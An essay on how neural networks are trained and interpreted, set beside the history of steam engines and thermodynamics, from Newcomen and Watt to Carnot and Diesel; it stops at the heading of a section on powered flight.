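# Scientific Understanding and Deliberate Design in Machine Learning

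## How neural networks are made, and the dispute about understanding them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people get a program to do a task by fitting it to examples instead of writing out the rules. Its main tool is the neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The chatbots and coding assistants now in everyday use run on networks with billions of weights or more. The people who make such a network choose how to train it, but the training process sets the weights. They often cannot predict what abilities and habits a training run will produce, or explain afterwards why it produced them. Since 2017, researchers have argued in public over whether this is a defect of the field or an ordinary stage in a technology's development.

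### What people choose and what training sets

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide a training set-up into four parts. The architecture is the arrangement of simple operations that turn an input into an output. The data are the training examples. The objective is a formula for the loss, a score of how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule is the procedure for changing the weights to reduce the loss. People also choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change, such as the number of neurons in a layer or the size of each change to the weights.

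The usual learning rule is gradient descent, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is the learning rate.

A network with a single weight can illustrate gradient descent. The network multiplies its input by the weight to give a prediction, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 10. If the weight starts at 3, the prediction is 6, and with squared error as the objective the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so a larger weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The prediction rises to 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 5, which gives exactly 10.

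With a learning rate of 0.3, the same procedure fails. One step moves the weight past the target to 7.8, where the loss is 31.36, and the next moves it back to 1.08, where the loss is about 61. In this toy case, anyone can work out beforehand which learning rates will fail. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 8η, so any learning rate above 0.25 makes the error grow.

A large language model goes through the same kind of step with billions of weights at once, and the slope for each weight depends on the others, so no comparable line of algebra covers it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes practitioners who set hyperparameters by extensive search, manual tuning and intuition because they have few principles for choosing the right values. As Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient of a run, which is more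 than most sciences can do with their subject. Researchers also know the equations that govern each step, but they cannot see from them where training will lead.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over very large bodies of text, adjusting its weights at each step to make the next token (a word or a piece of one) more probable. For Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers released their training data, pretraining took up to 5.9 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). A "midtraining" stage on material such as mathematics and code took another 100 billion, and an extension for long documents took 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the size of the model. Post-training, the later stages that shape behaviour, took about 45 billion according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), less than a hundredth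 of the pretraining total.

Those few tokens turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this changes all of the model's weights. Preference tuning comes next. People rank alternative answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program, such as one that runs the model's code against a test or checks its answer against a known one. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

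Verma's book catalogues failed training runs and their repairs. It illustrates guess-and-check well, with a model being trained, evaluated and retrained with an adjusted recipe, without a theory that predicts which adjustment will work. In one case the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma used only one or a few graphics processors, so the book doesn't show how often the largest companies have the same problems. Verma also notes that the published record is mostly of runs that worked, a caution that applies at any scale.

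### Reading a trained network

Interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal activity and weights. When a network processes an input, each neuron takes a numerical value called its activation. A feature is a pattern in these activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. It is often a direction in the space of all possible activation values. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a feature and rely on working assumptions.

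A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations, such as whether a claim in the text is false. A probe that works shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

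According to Amodei, most single neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of different words and concepts. To address this problem, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which represents the model's activations as a small number of active features from a very large set. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts.

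Steering means adding or removing a feature's direction in the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Three things people mean by "understanding"

People who say that nobody understands neural networks and people who deny it are often talking about different achievements.

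Developers can predict some aggregate results of training. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's average prediction error from its size, data and computation. Nguyen counts such laws among the few tools in deep learning that extrapolate well, since developers can use them to forecast the final error before training. But the forecast is an average over all the text, so it doesn't predict whether the model will flatter its users or invent references.

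OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an unusually complete explanation of an internal mechanism. The researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of the weights forced to zero, then cut a model down to the smallest piece that could still do a given task. One task was to end quoted text in Python code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. Two neurons in the first layer turn the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later layer copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the text. This circuit still works without the rest of the model, and the model failed when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained.

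A third achievement is knowing which intervention produces a desired property. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance, for example, needs to know what to change in the data, the objective or the learning rule. The other two achievements do not supply this knowledge. A scaling law does not cover admissions of ignorance, and a wiring diagram of the quotation-mark circuit does not show which training examples produced it. A developer can gain useful knowledge of this kind without the other two, by seeing the same change produce the same effect in many different models.

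Deliberate design depends on this knowledge of interventions. It means specifying a property of a system in advance and having good reason, before testing, to expect the chosen procedure to produce it. The reason may be a theorem, a well-tested regularity or an analysis of the network's internals. A lucky hunch or a good test score after the fact does not qualify.

OpenAI's experiment is a borderline case of deliberate design. The researchers wanted a readable network and made what they called a bet that forcing weights to zero would produce one. They found that more zeros made circuits simpler but models less capable, and that increasing model size partly offset the loss of capability. These results give anyone training a similar sparse model grounds, which the original team lacked, for expecting it to be readable.

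Design of this sort comes in degrees, as the quotation mark example shows. At one extreme, a programmer writes a rule by hand that stores the opening mark and prints it again at the end. At the other, a developer accepts any network that gets the test examples right. One such network might copy the opening mark, while another might have learned that double marks are more common in a certain kind of file, and would pass the same test but fail on other files. Between the extremes, a developer could require the network to get the right answer by copying, and let training determine which neurons do the copying. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that sells interpretability, describes this middle ground as "currently unoccupied". That is too strong, since anyone who chooses training data with a purpose is already partly in it. Amodei borrows the researcher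 Chris Olah's remark that these systems are grown more than built, but his comparison of the developer to a gardener who picks the species and sets up a trellis also implies that the developer specifies something.

### The alchemy speech and its answer

The public dispute began in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won its Test of Time award for an older paper on random features, a technique for speeding up a mathematically well-understood family of methods. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

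Rahimi did not mean that machine learning failed to work. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reported that month that his speech credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and a number of medicines. But they also thought they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to discard two thousand years of their theories during the scientific revolution. Rahimi was troubled that machine learning systems were entering health care and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

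Rahimi and Recht's technical evidence concerned gradient descent. They had cases in which changing how a computer rounds numbers, or the order in which it adds them, disrupted training. They also had a two-layer network on which gradient descent never settled at a minimum. Within days they corrected the rounding case in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). A colleague had traced it to an ordinary software bug in which rounding changed one setting of a popular learning rule from 0.999 to 1, causing divisions by zero. The cases about the order of addition stood, as did the two-layer network, which behaved in much the same way after they made the problem far less extreme.

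*An Addendum to Alchemy* also makes a better argument than any of these examples, which is that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent, or a close relative, can train it. The surviving architectures therefore suit that learning rule, and a faster rule may give worse results on new data. If this is right, the success of gradient descent is not evidence that it is inherently better than other rules, and an engineer cannot improve one part of the system without disturbing the rest.

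Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong, because engineering artefacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before the theory of flight, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. LeCun thought this happened because theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and don't take up a complicated one until it matters in practice. Criticising the field for lacking theory, LeCun argued, was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the theory of heat engines.

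LeCun also thought the speech was dangerous. He said researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would converge. He compared their move to methods with proofs to searching for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that the keys are somewhere else. His list of those methods included random features, the subject of the prize-winning paper.

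This episode is the most direct part of LeCun's case because it concerns the technology in dispute. If he is right, a demand for guarantees set the field back a decade. Rahimi and Recht, however, were not demanding guarantees. Within hours, Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "Math for math's sake won't help." He thought the problem was teaching, because newcomers met whole models that worked and nobody could show them the small building blocks. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, and he praised the alchemical style for its speed. In the addendum, he and Recht explained that they chiefly meant rigour in the sense of controlled experiments like those physicists run, that they did not want to slow invention, and that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. They also said they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, which is a little hard to reconcile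 with a speech that contrasted alchemy with the knowledge a society ought to build on.

LeCun called understanding the very purpose of many people at the conference, mentioned a workshop for mathematicians that he was helping to organise, and told Rahimi to work on the theory. He raised his main doubt in a second reply, which Synced quoted. He suggested that there might be no simple theorems specific to neural networks, just as there is no exact general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. This is a fair warning, but engineers plot the courses of spacecraft by computing approximate answers to that problem, so a lack of simple theorems would not by itself make deliberate design impossible.

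Yiran Chen of Duke University tried to reconcile the two positions by suggesting that they hardly conflicted, since Rahimi wanted better explanations and LeCun held that networks could solve problems without them. That leaves out what Rahimi and Recht had said about evidence. The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár addressed this point in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, where he accepted methods without a theory but not sloppy evaluation of them. He thought that trying countless variants, tuning by hand and reporting the best run as strong evidence amounted to a very weak statistical test. LeCun had recalled that reviewers once rejected neural networks for lacking proofs, and Huszár added that they now rejected promising ideas that didn't achieve record scores.

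Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed the car keys analogy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post for Windows on Theory. He argued that LeCun was right if the goal is to find the keys, but that it makes sense for someone who wants to learn the terrain to begin where the light is and work outwards. Barak compared machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key methods gave it foundations, a period he describes to students as alchemy.

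In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson reported for the journal *Science* that Rahimi and collaborators presented a paper with further examples and some modest remedies in Vancouver on 30 April 2018. They proposed that researchers remove the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes, and check whether a gain in one area hides a loss in another. In a passage of the article that MindBlog (2018) reproduced, François Chollet of Google complained that people tuned learning rates by "folklore and magic spells".

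### Anomaly or normal stage

The technology has changed a great deal since then, but the disagreement has changed less. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and Goodfire calls it a "surprising anomaly". Nguyen agrees that AI departs sharply from the usual pattern of science, but notes a difficulty with comparing it to alchemy, since medicine also works with incomplete theories and nobody calls doctors alchemists. Nguyen answers that a doctor can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the molecule, whereas a strange output from a network might come from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the learning rule, the data or some mixture of these. The 2017 addendum suggests another answer, which is that medicine can use controlled trials to find out that a treatment works, and for whom, well before anyone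 knows why.

On the other side, Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in daily practice and that training large models is still more alchemy than science. They see this as familiar, because technology has often preceded theory, and they expect the theory to follow. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, for such complex systems, practice must come before theory and may always stay ahead of it.

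If "normal" means that theory comes late, developers can hope to leave guess-and-check behind. If it means that theory never catches up, deliberate design will have to rely on something else, such as well-tested regularities or direct readings of the network, or developers will go on finding out what they have made by testing it. Both meanings of "normal" draw on the example of the steam engine, as LeCun did. How much that example supports them depends on what Watt and his successors knew, and what kind of knowledge it was, before anyone had a science of heat and work.

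## Steam engines before and after thermodynamics

LeCun had his dates right. Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, in 1824. But engine builders in the century between did not rely on guesswork alone, and thermodynamics took longer to help their successors, and helped them less, than people often assume.

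### Newcomen's engine and Smeaton's trials

Steam power began as applied science. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) traces the first machines to the discoveries of Torricelli, Pascal and Boyle about air pressure. In 1690 Denis Papin showed that steam condensing under a piston leaves a vacuum, and that the atmosphere then pushes the piston down hard enough to lift a weight. Nobody at the time could predict how much work a given amount of heat would do.

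Newcomen, an ironmonger, turned Papin's demonstration into a working pump. A boiler filled a vertical cylinder with steam at about atmospheric pressure. A valve closed, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere drove the piston down, which raised the pump rods hanging from the other end of a rocking beam. The weight of the rods then pulled the piston back up. Each cycle heated and cooled the cylinder, so the engine burned a great deal of coal just to reheat it.

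Builders scaled the engine by rule of thumb. Atmospheric pressure is fixed, so an engine of twice the power needed a piston of twice the area, and so a diameter about 40% larger. In 1721 Henry Beighton published a table of cylinder and pump sizes that people who were bad at arithmetic could use. Such rules were reliable only near the sizes people had already built. Marten Triewald, who had built several engines in north-east England, built one with a 36-inch cylinder, an almost unprecedented size, at a Swedish mine in 1728. Its parts were badly proportioned and it kept breaking down. The mine abandoned it in 1734.

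John Smeaton replaced the rules of thumb with controlled experiments, much like those Rahimi and Recht wanted from machine learning. He surveyed the engines around Newcastle in 1769, built an experimental engine at his house, and changed one part at a time. He used the results to draw up a table of the best proportions for each size of engine.

Engineers measured fuel efficiency by "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on one bushel of coal. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844) gives an average duty of 5.59 million for fifteen engines in Smeaton's survey. Their duties ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million, a wide spread for machines of one type. Pole thought the engine had barely improved between about 1720 and Smeaton's work, so these figures are a fair guide to the earlier decades too. Smeaton's own engine of 1772 reached 9.45 million.

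According to Pole, Smeaton also promised that a large engine for Kronstadt in Russia would raise 24,300 tons of water by 53 feet on a stated quantity of coal, which works out at a duty of 10.6 million. This was deliberate design without a theory of heat. He specified the performance beforehand and based his prediction on careful trials of engines of the same kind. Those trials could not lead him to a different kind of engine.

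### Watt's condenser and Black's latent heat

James Watt, a scientific instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, met the problem while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine. He first tried small changes to the existing design. He made a cylinder of wood, which absorbs less heat than metal, and adjusted the jet to spray only enough water to condense the steam. These changes kept the cylinder hotter and saved fuel, but the engine lost power. Water boils far below 100°C in a near-vacuum, so some of the injected water boiled in the hot cylinder and the new steam spoiled the vacuum.

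Watt now understood that the cylinder had to stay hot to save fuel but get cold to give full power. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

Historians disagree about how much Watt's condenser owed to Joseph Black, the Glasgow chemist who discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting hotter. John Robison, who knew both men, did the most to spread the view that the condenser applied Black's discovery, but he is an unreliable witness. Watt denied that he had been Black's pupil, though not that latent heat bore on his work. He and his son also had an interest in presenting the invention as Watt's alone.

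The physics suggests that Watt's separate condenser depended only modestly on the theory of latent heat. Latent heat explains why a little steam can warm a lot of cold water, and so why the engine needed so much water to condense its steam. But the reasons for using a second vessel were that rewarming the cylinder wasted fuel and that water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum. William Cullen, a professor of chemistry at Glasgow, had published the finding about boiling in 1756. Nuvolari notes that Watt knew of Cullen's result and did further experiments himself. So Watt had sound knowledge of particular facts about steam, some of it from academic chemists, but no theory of how heat becomes work.

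Watt's pumping engines first reached a duty of about 18 million and later about 26 million, and Smeaton conceded that they performed twice as well as his own. Watt then dominated engine building until 1800 because his patent covered any engine in which steam, rather than the atmosphere, pushed the piston. He also opposed high-pressure steam because he feared that exploding boilers would discredit steam power.

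### The Cornish engines and the monthly reports

The next large gain came from the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, where coal arrived by sea and was expensive. Around 1812 Richard Trevithick began building engines that used steam at high pressure. A valve admitted steam for only the first part of the stroke, sometimes as little as a tenth, and the trapped steam then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. In a letter reproduced by Grace's Guide, Trevithick put the duty of one of his first such engines at 40 million, nearly double that of any other engine in the county.

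Inventors' letters are poor evidence of how well engines performed. *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication that the Cornish mine owners paid for from 1811, is better. In it Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, gave each engine's duty, dimensions, load, coal consumption and speed. Lean reported on 21 engines in 1812, and his successors reported on 61 in 1838. One engine from Watt's firm, at the Stray Park mine, had a duty of 16 million at its first report and 32 million about three years later.

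Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that the reports partly made up for the lack of a theory. Boiler, valves, steam pressure and pumps all affected an engine's performance, and nobody could calculate their joint effect. Because dozens of engines were measured in the same way, an engineer could see which features went with high duty, copy them and try a small change. Cornish engineers also mostly stopped taking out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% in the period before 1813 to 0.9% in the four decades after, when it led the world in fuel efficiency. Samuel Grose did not patent the heat insulation he introduced in 1826, although a scientific friend advised him to. Over the next two years the duty of the best engine rose from 45 million to 77 million.

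The records were reliable enough to base a contract on. In 1838 the East London Waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine for £7,600 on condition that it keep up a duty of 90 million for twelve months, with a penalty if it fell short.

Duty can be converted into the share of the coal's energy that an engine turned into useful work. One foot-pound is 1.356 joules. The weight of a bushel depended on the coal. Nuvolari gives 84 pounds for Newcastle coal, and Pole about 94 pounds for the Welsh coal burned in Cornwall. The percentages below are based on an energy content of 30 megajoules per kilogram, a reasonable figure for good steam coal.

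| Engines | Duty (millions) | Bushel | Share of coal's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle, average of fifteen, 1769 | 5.6 | 84 lb | 0.7% |
| Smeaton's improved engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 84 lb | 1.1% |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, average of seventeen, 1793 | 19.6 | 94 lb | 2.1% |
| Watt engine at Herland mine, 1798 | 27 | 94 lb | 2.9% |
| Cornish reports, average, 1812 | 19.3 | 94 lb | 2.0% |
| Cornish reports, average, 1835 | 47.8 | 94 lb | 5.1% |
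| Cornish reports, best engine, 1835 | 91.7 | 94 lb | 9.7% |

These percentages are approximate. Nuvolari quotes a rule of thumb of 0.15% for each million of duty, which would put the best engine of 1835 at nearly 14%. But that rule implies coal containing only about 24 megajoules per kilogram, less than good Welsh coal. The early Cornish figures are also less certain than the later ones. Pole considered the Herland engine the best on record from Watt's time, but Nuvolari cites two Watt engines from 1792 with duties of 32 and 35 million.

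The choice of heat value hardly affects the comparison over time. Per pound of coal, the average Cornish engine of 1835 did nearly eight times the work of the average Newcastle engine of 1769, and the best Cornish engine did about eleven times the work of the best Newcastle engine. Engineers made all this progress without a correct theory of the steam engine. Carnot's book had been in print for eleven years by 1835, but they had ignored it.

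### Carnot's limit

Carnot was a French military engineer who wanted to know how much work a given quantity of heat could yield. Most engineers of his day compared steam to the water that turns a mill wheel. They thought steam drove the engine by its pressure, and that heat mattered only because it made the steam. So they expected a small amount of steam at high pressure to do the same work as a large amount at low pressure, just as a little water falling a long way does the same work as a lot falling a short way. This left them unable to explain why the Cornish engines used so much less coal.

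Carnot kept the comparison with the water wheel but argued that the important fall in an engine is the fall in temperature. In his account, an engine gets work from heat as the heat passes from a hot body to a cold one.

He then imagined an ideal engine in which heat flows only across vanishingly small temperature differences. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, traces this idea to the work of Carnot's father Lazare, who had shown that ordinary machines waste least when their parts never collide. The ideal engine can run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. If another engine could get more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the hot body and still have work to spare. That would be perpetual motion, so if perpetual motion is impossible, no engine can do better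 than the ideal one.

The argument never mentions steam, cylinders or valves. As Norton emphasises, the limit depends only on the two temperatures, and it is the same whether the engine runs on steam, alcohol vapour or mercury. Its modern form is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero, which means adding 273 to the figure in degrees Celsius.

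With a condenser at 40°C (313 K), steam at 100°C (373 K) gives an efficiency limit of 1 − 313/373, about 16%. Steam at 160°C (433 K) raises the limit to 1 − 313/433, about 28%. In a closed boiler, steam at 160°C has a pressure about six times that of the atmosphere. High pressure helps because the steam is hotter, but the engine benefits only if the steam cools by expanding before it reaches the condenser.

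Carnot could not have written this formula. He accepted the standard theory that heat is an indestructible fluid, called caloric, which passes through the engine undiminished. In the 1840s James Joule stirred water with a paddle wheel driven by a falling weight, and showed that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, drew attention back to Carnot's book and proposed the absolute scale of temperature. Rudolf Clausius reconciled Carnot's result with Joule's in 1850 by explaining that an engine turns part of its heat into work and must give up the rest to the cold body.

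Trials had already led engineers to high pressure and expansion, but they could not show how much more engines could improve. When Watt inspected the Herland engine, which had a duty of 27 million, he pronounced it perfect and expected no further improvement. In 1838, when the best Cornish engine had a duty of 84 million, the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish reports must be exaggerated, as Nuvolari recounts.

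Carnot's limit is much higher. Cornish boilers commonly ran at 40 pounds per square inch, which corresponds to steam at about 142°C. With the condenser at 40°C, any engine could turn at most about 24.5% of the heat into work, which is a duty of roughly 230 million if the boiler wastes nothing. So the best Cornish engines were at about two-fifths of the limit when Palmer thought they had passed it. A wrong theory of limits can be worse than none, since Palmer's led him to reject good measurements.

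### From the theory to the engine room

Engineers took about thirty years to make use of Carnot's work. Émile Clapeyron put it into mathematical form in 1834, but they ignored that too. Engineers in Glasgow, where William Rankine held the chair of engineering, were the first to apply the theory systematically. In 1859 Rankine published a manual that explained thermodynamics to engine builders.

John Elder, a Glasgow builder of ships' engines, belonged to Rankine's circle. In 1853 he and his partner patented a compound engine, in which steam expands first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one. The temperature of each cylinder varies less as a result, so less steam is wasted by condensing on its walls. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* describes how Elder fitted such engines to steamships on the Pacific coast of South America, where good coal came only by sailing ship,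 on a round trip of 19,000 miles. One of the steamships, the *Valparaiso*, burned 25% less coal than an equivalent ship with single-cylinder engines.

The compound engine predates Elder. Jonathan Hornblower patented one in 1781, and Arthur Woolf built a high-pressure version in the following century. Woolf relied on a mistaken theory that steam at 20 pounds per square inch could expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere, and steam at 30 pounds to thirty times. He therefore made the small cylinder far too small, and when the engine performed worse than he expected, he looked for a leak, but there was none.

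After years of trial and error, Woolf's compound engines worked well, and by 1824 French factories had about 300 of them. In Cornwall, a direct test in 1825 found that a compound engine and a single-cylinder engine had the same duty, about 42 million, so the mines chose the cheaper single cylinder. According to Nuvolari, compounding saves fuel only above 60 or 70 pounds per square inch, and the highest pressure in the Cornish reports was 60. Engineers who thought only about pressure had no reason to expect such a threshold. Thermodynamics contributed to design by showing when this old idea would work. Elder, who understood the engine in terms of heat, was probably the first to notice that compounding saved fuel at pressures above those in normal use.

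In the 1860s a typical ocean steamship burned five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. By about 1890 an engine that expanded its steam in three stages, at 160 pounds per square inch, burned a pound and a half. Efficiency rose from about 4% to 13%, assuming the heat value for coal used in the table.

The Cornish record suggests that theory deserves less credit for this improvement. The best pumping engine of 1835 burned about two pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. The comparison is not quite fair, because a ship's engine has a harder job than a mine pump. But 160-pound steam is at about 188°C, which raises Carnot's limit to 32%, and the engine of 1890 still reached only about two-fifths of its limit. On these rough numbers, half a century of progress came from hotter steam, which thermodynamics did justify pursuing, and hardly at all from getting closer to Carnot's limit.

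Even after theory caught up with the steam engine, engineers still had to test their designs. The main obstacle to calculating a design was steam condensing on the cylinder walls. Heat passed from steam to metal and back on every stroke, in a way that nobody could work out from first principles. James Ewing, an authority on the steam engine, wrote in 1910 that questions about pressure, speed, insulation and compounding "must in the main be settled by an appeal to experiment".

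The theory was more useful for diagnosis. Duty measures the boiler, engine and pump together, so an engineer with a low figure could not tell which was at fault. Once engineers knew that an engine converts heat into work, they could track the heat from boiler to condenser and find where it escaped. They could also compare an engine with an ideal one working between the same temperatures. In 1896, British engineers set up a committee to agree on such a standard. The introduction to *Report of the Committee appointed on the 31st March, 1896*, by Kennedy, Beare and colleagues, is for readers who care about steam-engine economy but know no thermodynamics, so many in the profession evidently still knew none 72 years after Carnot.

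### Diesel's attempt to design from the theory

Rudolf Diesel started with Carnot's limit and tried to design an engine from it. He had studied thermodynamics in Munich, and in the early 1890s he patented what he called a rational heat engine. A piston would compress air until it reached about 800°C, hot enough to ignite fuel without a spark. The fuel would then enter slowly while the air expanded, so that the heat from burning offset the cooling from expansion and kept the temperature constant, as in Carnot's ideal engine while it takes in heat. For an engine working between 800°C and surrounding air at 20°C, Carnot's limit is an efficiency of 73%.

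Diesel's plan called for pressures of up to 250 atmospheres, far beyond what anyone could build. A worse fault was that such a cycle yields very little work per stroke compared with the work of compressing the air, so friction would have consumed most of the output. By 1893 he had given up burning the fuel at constant temperature. He let it burn at roughly constant pressure, so that the temperature rose, and settled for much lower compression. He had also hoped to do without water cooling but had to add it.

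Professor Moritz Schröter tested Diesel's engine in February 1897, after about four years of trials at a factory in Augsburg, and measured an efficiency of 26.2%. This was about twice the figure for the best ships' engines of 1890, and about a third of the limit Diesel had started from. Diesel took his central idea, to make the air very hot by compression before burning any fuel, from thermodynamics, which also gave him good reason to expect high efficiency. His engine is the strongest example of deliberate design in the history of heat engines, but it still took years of guess-and-check to get it running.

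### Did thermodynamics make boilers safer?

Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, uses the steam engine to argue for interpretability. In a 2025 interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he said that early engineers made boilers bigger and raised the pressure, and that engines blew up because nobody knew the ideal size or pressure. After thermodynamics, he said, "things started becoming a lot safer, a lot more reliable". He dated the invention of the steam engine to the early seventeenth century, about a hundred years too early.

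The first century of steam does not fit this account. Newcomen's engine ran on steam at about the pressure of the air, so there was little risk of explosion. The historian Donald Cardwell, quoted by Nuvolari, called it "the safest prime mover ever invented". The danger came with high-pressure steam after 1800, but Cornwall used it for decades with few accidents. The county's records show no boiler explosions from 1831 to 1850, when the Cornish engine was at its best and its engineers had no correct theory of heat. When other parts of Britain took up high pressure in the 1840s, some operators recklessly put bricks on the safety valves to get more power, which Carnot's formula would not have prevented.

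Thermodynamics also does not supply the ideal pressure Ho mentions. By Carnot's formula, hotter steam is always better, and in a boiler hotter steam means higher pressure. The limit on pressure comes from the strength of the metal. In a thin cylindrical shell,

stress = pressure × radius / thickness.

In a boiler six feet across with half-inch plates, steam at 40 pounds per square inch puts a stress of 2,880 pounds per square inch on the iron. At 160 pounds, the stress is 11,520, before allowing for rivet holes and rust. An engineer who followed the theory and raised the pressure to gain efficiency therefore made the boiler more dangerous unless he also strengthened it.

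People learned to make boilers stronger mostly by breaking things. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with money from the American government, tested boiler iron and copper at different temperatures and investigated the causes of explosions. The internal flue of a Cornish boiler, the large tube that held the fire, tended to collapse at around 50 pounds per square inch. In 1844, six years before Clausius's paper, William Fairbairn and a partner patented a boiler with two smaller flues. Nuvolari reports that this type could withstand up to 300 pounds per square inch. Fairbairn later crushed model flues to find out how their strength depended on their length and width.

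Inspection and insurance came next. In 1855 Fairbairn helped found an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers and reported on their safety and efficiency. Nuvolari notes that it was modeled on the Cornish engine reports, but only a small share of steam users joined. Commercial boiler insurance began in Manchester a few years later, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in the United States in 1866. Insurers had a direct reason to find corroded plates before they burst. From 1882 British law required owners to report explosions to the government, which could hold an inquiry into the cause.

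The United States still had several hundred boiler explosions a year in the early 1900s, decades after Rankine's manual, which suggests that thermodynamics was not the remedy. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for building boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Such codes cover materials, plate thickness, joints, safety valves and testing.

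Some evidence supports Ho. In 1854 Rankine recommended hot-air engines partly for safety, according to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*. He pointed out that steam at 650°F (343°C) has a pressure of 2,100 pounds per square inch, while engineers had already run air engines at that temperature without danger. Rankine was thinking about safety in terms of heat, but air engines never spread beyond small domestic uses. More efficient engines also need less steam for the same work, and so a smaller boiler. Thermodynamics therefore contributed something to safety, but the main causes of improvement seem to have been stronger boilers, regular inspection and enforceable rules.

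Ho also said that people got a long way with steam by treating it as a black box. They did, but the best of them measured what was happening inside the engine. In 1796 Watt's assistant John Southern attached a pencil to a small pressure gauge on the cylinder and let the engine move a sheet of paper beneath it. The pencil drew a closed loop showing the pressure at each point of the stroke, and the area of the loop gave the work done. Watt's firm used this instrument, the indicator, to adjust valves and to measure how much power a cotton mill needed, and kept it secret until about 1826. The indicator is a better precedent for interpretability than Ho's, because engineers benefited from measuring the engine's internal state directly decades before anyone could explain it. Clapeyron drew the ideal engine's cycle as the same kind of loop when he set out Carnot's theory in 1834.

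## Other technologies compared, and the limits of the comparison

Steam engineers ran good trials before they had a theory of heat. Aeroplane makers used measurements in place of a theory of lift. The promoters of the first Atlantic telegraph cable had a correct theory and mostly ignored it. Drug companies still find medicines sometimes without knowing how they work. Goodfire prefers a comparison with breeding, which in some ways fits neural networks better than a comparison with any machine.

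### Powered flight

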